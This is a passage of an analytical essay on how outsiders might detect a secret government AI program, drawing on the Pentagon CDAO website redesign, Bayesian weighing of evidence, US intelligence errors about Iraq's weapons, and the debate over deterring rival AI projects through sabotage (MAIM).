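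Before the redesign, CDAO's *Leadership* page gave the names and biographies of nine officials, including the director of the Maven battlefield system. The office's home page described seven priority projects, such as one to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours, not years." By November 24, the leadership page named only the office's head, Cameron Stanley, and his deputy. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the redesign had removed basic details about the office's priorities and structure. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running Maven.

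Ordinary explanations fit these facts better than a secret program does. An office with "super intelligence" in its name had hidden most of its leaders, and Stanley had promised to "harness the full power of sovereign Super Intelligence" for military superiority. But the name does not mark a technical advance, because President Trump had ordered all federal agencies in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence." The office was also redesigning its site in stages. An anonymous source told Vincent that the Maven director had left that post and suggested that several other senior jobs were empty. MeriTalk had earlier described a wave of departures that began with the second Trump administration.

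As a rough guess, the office would have a 30 percent chance of removing the names if it had a new secret program, and a 25 percent chance if it had no program but had been renamed and had vacancies. The removal would then be 1.2 times as likely with a program as without one, which would raise a 10 percent estimate that a program exists to about 12 percent. The ratio might be lower, because an office trying to hide a program would do better to leave nine familiar names on its website than to give reporters a reason to ask about them.

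The biographies also show why hiring is a weak sign of a government's intentions. Stanley came to the office from Amazon Web Services, and two of the deputies had worked at Palantir. Both companies supply the Pentagon. Hires like these could make it easier to arrange a hosted program, but an office that buys commercial AI would recruit people who know the industry anyway.

The missing names matter because soldiers and members of Congress may need to know who is responsible when Maven goes wrong. A former military official told Vincent that transparency was essential because AI had become so involved in military missions. This is a complaint about accountability for a known program, and it would be justified even if the office had nothing else to hide.

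### Two errors about Iraq

Observers can miss a real program or mistake ordinary activity for one. American intelligence agencies made both mistakes in Iraq, and the first helped cause the second.

In November 1990, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq probably wouldn't have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated program. After the 1991 war, they discovered that Iraq had been pursuing several methods of enriching uranium and was much closer to a bomb than almost anyone had expected. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the presidential Silberman-Robb commission's 2005 report, found that this discovery led analysts to expect more hidden weapons.

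In October 2002, a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by US intelligence agencies, concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, had biological weapons and probably held up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. After the March 2003 invasion, investigators found no stockpile of biological weapons and no significant stockpile of chemical weapons. They also found no evidence that Iraq had tried to restart its nuclear weapons work after 1991.

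The most instructive mistake concerned high-strength aluminum tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Most agencies believed the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Analysts concentrated on whether the tubes could be used that way. They could, but they also had the same dimensions and material as the tubes in ordinary rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The analysts had in effect considered how well the tubes fitted a nuclear program without considering how well they fitted a rocket program, so they could not work out the likelihood ratio between the two.

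Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, and analysts dismissed this as a cover story. Iraq would have said this whether it was guilty or innocent, so the denial should hardly have changed the estimate. The commission concluded that analysts had built a theory that "almost could not be disproved," because they treated evidence both for and against it as support. This contradicts Bayesian reasoning. If finding a secret file would raise the probability that a program exists, then a search that finds no file must lower it, if only slightly. An analyst would make the same mistake by treating an AI company's lack of leaks as proof of how well it keeps secrets.

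The agencies also mistook repeated reports for confirmation. Nearly all their information about mobile biological weapons plants came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had invented it. The president's daily briefings made the wider problem worse, because a steady series of reports suggested mounting evidence even when they all came from the same source.

The State Department's intelligence bureau and the Department of Energy doubted that the tubes suited centrifuges. The National Security Archive (2013), an American group that publishes declassified documents, found that every dissent noted in the estimate turned out to be right. The dissenters saw much the same evidence as everyone else, so a lack of information does not fully explain the error.

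Politics may have affected how leaders used the estimate. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had shaped the analysts' judgments. But in British government notes from July 2002, posted by the National Security Archive, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service reports after talks in Washington that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy." Both accounts could be true if analysts sincerely believed a weak case and leaders who already wanted war welcomed it. A government that wants a reason to act against a foreign AI company could also cite suspicious signs and omit their ordinary explanations.

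### False alarms and deterrence by sabotage

How an observer should weigh the two errors depends on what it plans to do. Acting on a suspicion makes sense when the probability of a program, multiplied by the harm from ignoring a real one, exceeds the probability of innocence multiplied by the harm from a false alarm. If the probability of a program is 21 percent, a false alarm has to do less than about a quarter as much harm as a miss. Asking a company questions would easily meet that condition, but attacking its data center almost certainly would not, because the attack might start a war.

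This matters because some strategists want governments to threaten each other's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that if a state came close to building superintelligence, its rivals would fear for their survival whether or not it could control the system. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project, and a state that expected sabotage would hesitate to begin. The responses they describe escalate from espionage to covert tampering, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centers and power plants, and finally wider hostilities.

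Hendrycks and colleagues write that, under this arrangement, a state can expect to lose its project if any rival thinks the risk unacceptable, and they acknowledge that rumors alone can cause fear. They want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, partly so that nobody attacks a data center that only serves consumers. A government program hosted inside a commercial company would be especially hard to distinguish from consumer services. Fear of sabotage could also make civilian cover more attractive, since a rival would have to damage an ordinary business to reach the program.

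False alarms could easily outnumber real discoveries. Suppose a rival watches twenty companies, one of which hosts a program, and its analysts recognize a real program 80 percent of the time but wrongly suspect 10 percent of the other companies. On average, they would raise 0.8 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about 70 percent of their alarms would be wrong. A company might also blame a foreign government for a training run that failed because of an ordinary bug, since training runs, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, are unpredictable enough to disguise a cyberattack.

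Several critics think the plan asks too much of intelligence agencies. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to follow each other's progress than the plan assumes. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, describes the proposed red lines as unclear and impossible to monitor, and doubts that the threat of sabotage is credible. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that capable states would probably threaten projects they feared anyway, and that agreed measures could make this deterrence more stable. That is a fair point about motives, but governments would still need to identify which projects to fear.

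In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research institute RAND, Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, with no obvious moment at which an attack would be justified. Each side would watch the other with growing suspicion. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI progress, learn as much as possible about it, and make their own societies harder to damage. This would reduce the harm from a false alarm, which is a more realistic aim than preventing false alarms. As part of the proposal, he suggests that states might hide and disperse some of their AI computers to protect them from attack, but a rival could reasonably take a hidden data center as a sign of a secret program.

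### Proving a negative

A government falsely accused of running a secret program cannot clear itself with any single piece of evidence. The program might be in a data center that inspectors haven't seen, or a company might have falsified the records it handed over. A real program would need only one site and a few engineers who kept it secret, so each inspection that finds nothing reduces suspicion a little without eliminating it.

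Iraq made its own position worse. According to parts of a declassified 2006 CIA review published by Time, Iraqi leaders panicked when inspections after the 1991 war proved more intrusive than they had expected. They secretly destroyed much of what they had not declared, along with the evidence of it. Iraq had then largely disarmed but could not document how. The government became more open after Hussein Kamel defected in 1995, and by the end of that year most of what it said was accurate, in the review's judgment. But Western analysts remembered the earlier lies and took the new disclosures as further proof that Iraq could hide things.

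Saddam Hussein also had a reason to leave doubt about his weapons. After his capture, he told an FBI interviewer that he had misled inspectors and the world partly because he feared Iran. He had reason to shade his account for an American, but it fits the chief American weapons investigator's conclusion that Iraq mainly wanted to deter its neighbors. A government that is behind in AI might bluff in the same way, by letting a rival believe that one of its companies has a remarkable AI system in a classified building.

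A state accused of running a secret AI program would have additional trouble proving its innocence. Engineers can copy a set of weights to a drive and delete the original, so inspectors who find an empty server learn little about what it held a month earlier. The United States would have to reveal the lawful secrets on its classified computers to show that they held no secret training run.

An accused government can more realistically prove how much computing it has accounted for than prove that no program exists anywhere, because the first task can be finished. If inspectors could verify nearly all of a company's chip-hours, the remainder would set an upper limit on the size of any secret run there. The limit would apply only to the sites and dates inspectors had checked, and it would not show what the government intended to do with the models it had declared.
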